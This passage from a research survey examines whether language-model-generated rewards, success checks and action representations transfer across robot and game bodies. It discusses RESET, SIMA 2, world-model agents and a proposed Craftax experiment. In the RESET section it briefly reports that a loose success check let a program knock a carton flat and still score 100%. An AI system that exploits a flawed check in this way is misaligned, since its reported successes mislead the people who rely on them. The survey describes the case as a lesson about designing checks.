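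*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) came closer to reusing a generated reward on a changed body. Its simulated human has 206 joints and 700 muscles. A language model writes the reward, and a second model analyses a video of the resulting movement and suggests corrections. The team reused the reward for walking on flat ground, unchanged, on new terrain and on a body with weakened leg muscles, and report that it generalised. However, a planner chose most of the movements, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a reinforcement learning agent could learn from the same reward. The weakened body also has the same muscles to control as the healthy one.

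Their method also worked on a simulated ostrich, though probably with a reward refined for it. A body's shape may affect which reward works best. *RoboMoRe* (2025) starts from that idea and has a language model help design the robot's body and reward together, instead of fixing one while changing the other.

### The same success checks on four robots

A success check that refers only to objects should be easier to move than a full reward. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RESET* with eight tabletop tasks, such as stacking cups, opening a drawer and sweeping with a brush. A person demonstrated each task once on a two-armed robot called xTrainer. The system rebuilt the scene in a simulator and derived a success check from where the objects ended up. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote a control program, ran it in the simulated scene, read which step had failed and revised the code.

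Three other robots practised in the same scenes with the same checks, but without a demonstration. The team also ran xTrainer's finished programs on each robot with no practice.

| Robot | xTrainer's programs, unchanged | Average after practice | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrainer | | 97% | 73 of 80 |
| Dual-arm Franka | Five tasks at 94% or more | 96% | 76 of 80 |
| ARX LIFT2 | No successes | 80% | 61 of 80 |
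| Unitree G1 | One task, at 18% | 77% | 13 of 40 |

The Franka's arms are similar to xTrainer's, so most of the programs worked immediately. The LIFT2, which has arms mounted on a lift, and the G1, a humanoid with five-fingered hands, had to practise nearly everything. Even so, 78% of the functions in the LIFT2's final programs were identical to another robot's. A program can apparently fail completely on a new body even when most of its code is right.

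The checks transferred, but the programs transferred only between similar arms. Checking the outcome alone didn't provide enough information to learn from. When Sun and colleagues hid the records of which step had failed and reported only success or failure, xTrainer's programs for two of the tasks succeeded 12% and 0% of the time, instead of 100% and 98%. A reinforcement learning agent that receives only a sparse reward also isn't told which step failed, and it can't read an error log to find out.

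When robots share a check for whether a task is done, a mistake in the check can affect all of them. One task was to place a carton upright on a box. An earlier check accepted a carton in any position on the box, so a program that knocked the carton flat scored 100%. With that check, all four robots could have learned to do the same.

The G1's success rate on the four tasks it attempted physically fell from 84% in simulation to 33%. The success checks were still correct, but the simulation had kept the robot's lower body fixed. On the physical robot, the balance controller shifted the base whenever the arms moved.

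### Keeping the policy

Policies lose a lot of performance when they move to a new body, even if their designers planned for it. *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments* (2025) tested policies on six unfamiliar bodies in an obstacle-avoidance task. Without further training, they earned 7% to 69% of the return they reached after the whole network was retuned. Training only the decoder, the part of the network that produces the commands, raised this to between 65% and 89%. Replacing or retraining an old network's output is a reasonable start, but on some bodies the rest of the network needs to change too.

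#### One keyboard for every game

SIMA 2 avoids the problem by using the same action space in every game. It writes text that a program converts into mouse movements, mouse clicks and presses of any of 96 keys.

Researchers can therefore try the policy in a new game without changing the network. In Minecraft, which wasn't among its training games, SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types, compared with two for SIMA 1. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded at about 19% of a sample of these tasks on their first attempts. The SIMA Team also guided the agent through the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk*, a game about clearing slime from a planet with a suction tool. SIMA 2 inferred from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it should hold down the left mouse button.

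Even with a shared keyboard, the agent has to learn a new game's controls, because the same key can do different things in different games. SIMA 2 can often read what a key does from the screen, but a small network trained from scratch would have to find out by trial and error.

Precise, low-level control with a keyboard and mouse is also difficult, and the SIMA Team describes it as an open challenge for the whole field. SIMA 2 still struggles with combat partly for this reason. To hunt a deer in the game *Valheim*, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly before the deer runs. The team hopes that similar agents could eventually control physical robots, perhaps through a keyboard and mouse. That seems plausible for steering a robot that can already balance itself, but a keyboard and mouse would be poorly suited to setting the torque at a dozen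 joints.

#### The same commands under different rules

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, in which the player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. In both games, the model answers with "Up", "Down", "Left" or "Right", but the games otherwise have little in common.

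Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues taught each model to describe the current state of the game and predict the next one. This learned *world model* helped a lot within a game. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate at Sokoban to 59.8%, compared with 25.6% for reinforcement learning alone. But the Sokoban agent succeeded only 15.9% of the time on FrozenLake, slightly less than the same language model with no game training (17.2%).

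The agent already knew every command it needed, but what it had learned about boxes and walls did not help on ice, where a player who chooses "Left" may slide somewhere else. Performance dropped slightly, which may be noise because the results come from single runs, but there is no sign of a gain. Keeping the action space fixed was not enough for the policy to transfer.

#### Drawing the commands

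Another approach is to translate different robots' commands into a form that looks similar for all of them. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with drawings. For each movement a robot arm could make, the system draws the arm in the positions it would pass through, as seen from the robot's camera, with everything else black. A network receives the current camera image and five of these drawings and predicts, in compressed form, a video of what would happen. The system then carries out the movement whose predicted video best matches the instruction, such as putting a certain cube on a certain picture.

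The method plans its movements without generated rewards or a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it tests only whether a representation of actions can transfer. The training and test tasks used the same 12 motions but had different pictures, cube colours and instructions.

| How the network receives actions | Arm in the test | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Panda, used in training | 92% | 87% |
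| Drawings | xArm6, not used in training | 87% | 83% |
| Numbers, through a learned encoder | Apparently Panda | 74% | 24% |

In the first two rows, changing the arm caused a loss of only four or five percentage points. The encoder seems to have used the familiar arm throughout, so its fall from 74% to 24% came from new scenes and instructions. Comparing its 24% directly with the xArm6's 83% would confuse the effect of a new arm with the effect of new scenes and instructions.

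Li and colleagues also gave the planner candidate movements that the xArm6 could carry out, so it only had to recognise the right one. The drawings require a geometric model of the robot and the position of its camera, which most laboratories have. They suit robot arms because a joint command corresponds to a visible pose. A key that opens a menu cannot be drawn this way, and neither can a torque, whose effect depends on how the arm is already moving.

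#### Adapting with a few examples

Developers of commercial robot models still expect to collect some new data for each body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes transferring skills between robot bodies as something that "remains incredibly difficult". Google DeepMind's model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples of the task. It adapts using these examples, not generated rewards.

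General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra may not be an exception. Dong and colleagues caution that tests of these models do not establish whether their training included robot data, so it is unclear how new the robots' bodies are to the models.

### An experiment that changes only the commands

None of these experiments changes only the action space while keeping the tasks and rewards fixed. RESET comes closest because its robots shared scenes and success checks, but they also differed in reach, hands and cameras. Its learner was a coding agent, which can respond to a new interface by reading about it.

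Craftax-Classic would suit a cleaner test, with two versions of the game. One would keep the original 17 commands. The other would give the agent five keys and replace each command with a code of three key presses. The remaining 108 codes would do nothing for a turn. The game would pause until each code was complete, so that hunger and monsters advanced at the same rate in both versions. The agent would see which keys it had already pressed. An untrained agent's chance of issuing a particular command would drop from 1 in 17 to 1 in 125, but the check for a stone pickaxe would still be correct.

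Researchers would then train three agents on the version with keys:

- **Old archive:** CODE-SHARP's skills and rewards from the original version, with a new policy.
- **New archive:** A complete new run of CODE-SHARP with the keys.
- **Game rewards:** A standard agent that receives the game's own reward for each achievement.

All three would get the same number of game turns, and the discount factor would apply once per turn. Training the same three agents on the original version would show how much each one loses. If the old archive worked as well as the new one, there would be no need to repeat the search for tasks and rewards. If the new archive worked better, the skills found only in it would show what the old one lacked. If every agent failed even to collect wood, the obstacle would be exploration.

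This test would miss penalties on the commands, which matter more for robots. A second experiment could use one simulated arm that accepts either joint positions or torques. Eureka would search for a drawer-opening reward for each command type, and researchers would then train new policies on every combination of reward and command type. If each reward worked best with the commands it was written for, they could remove the penalties on actions and repeat the training. Any remaining gap in performance would have to come from the rest of the reward.
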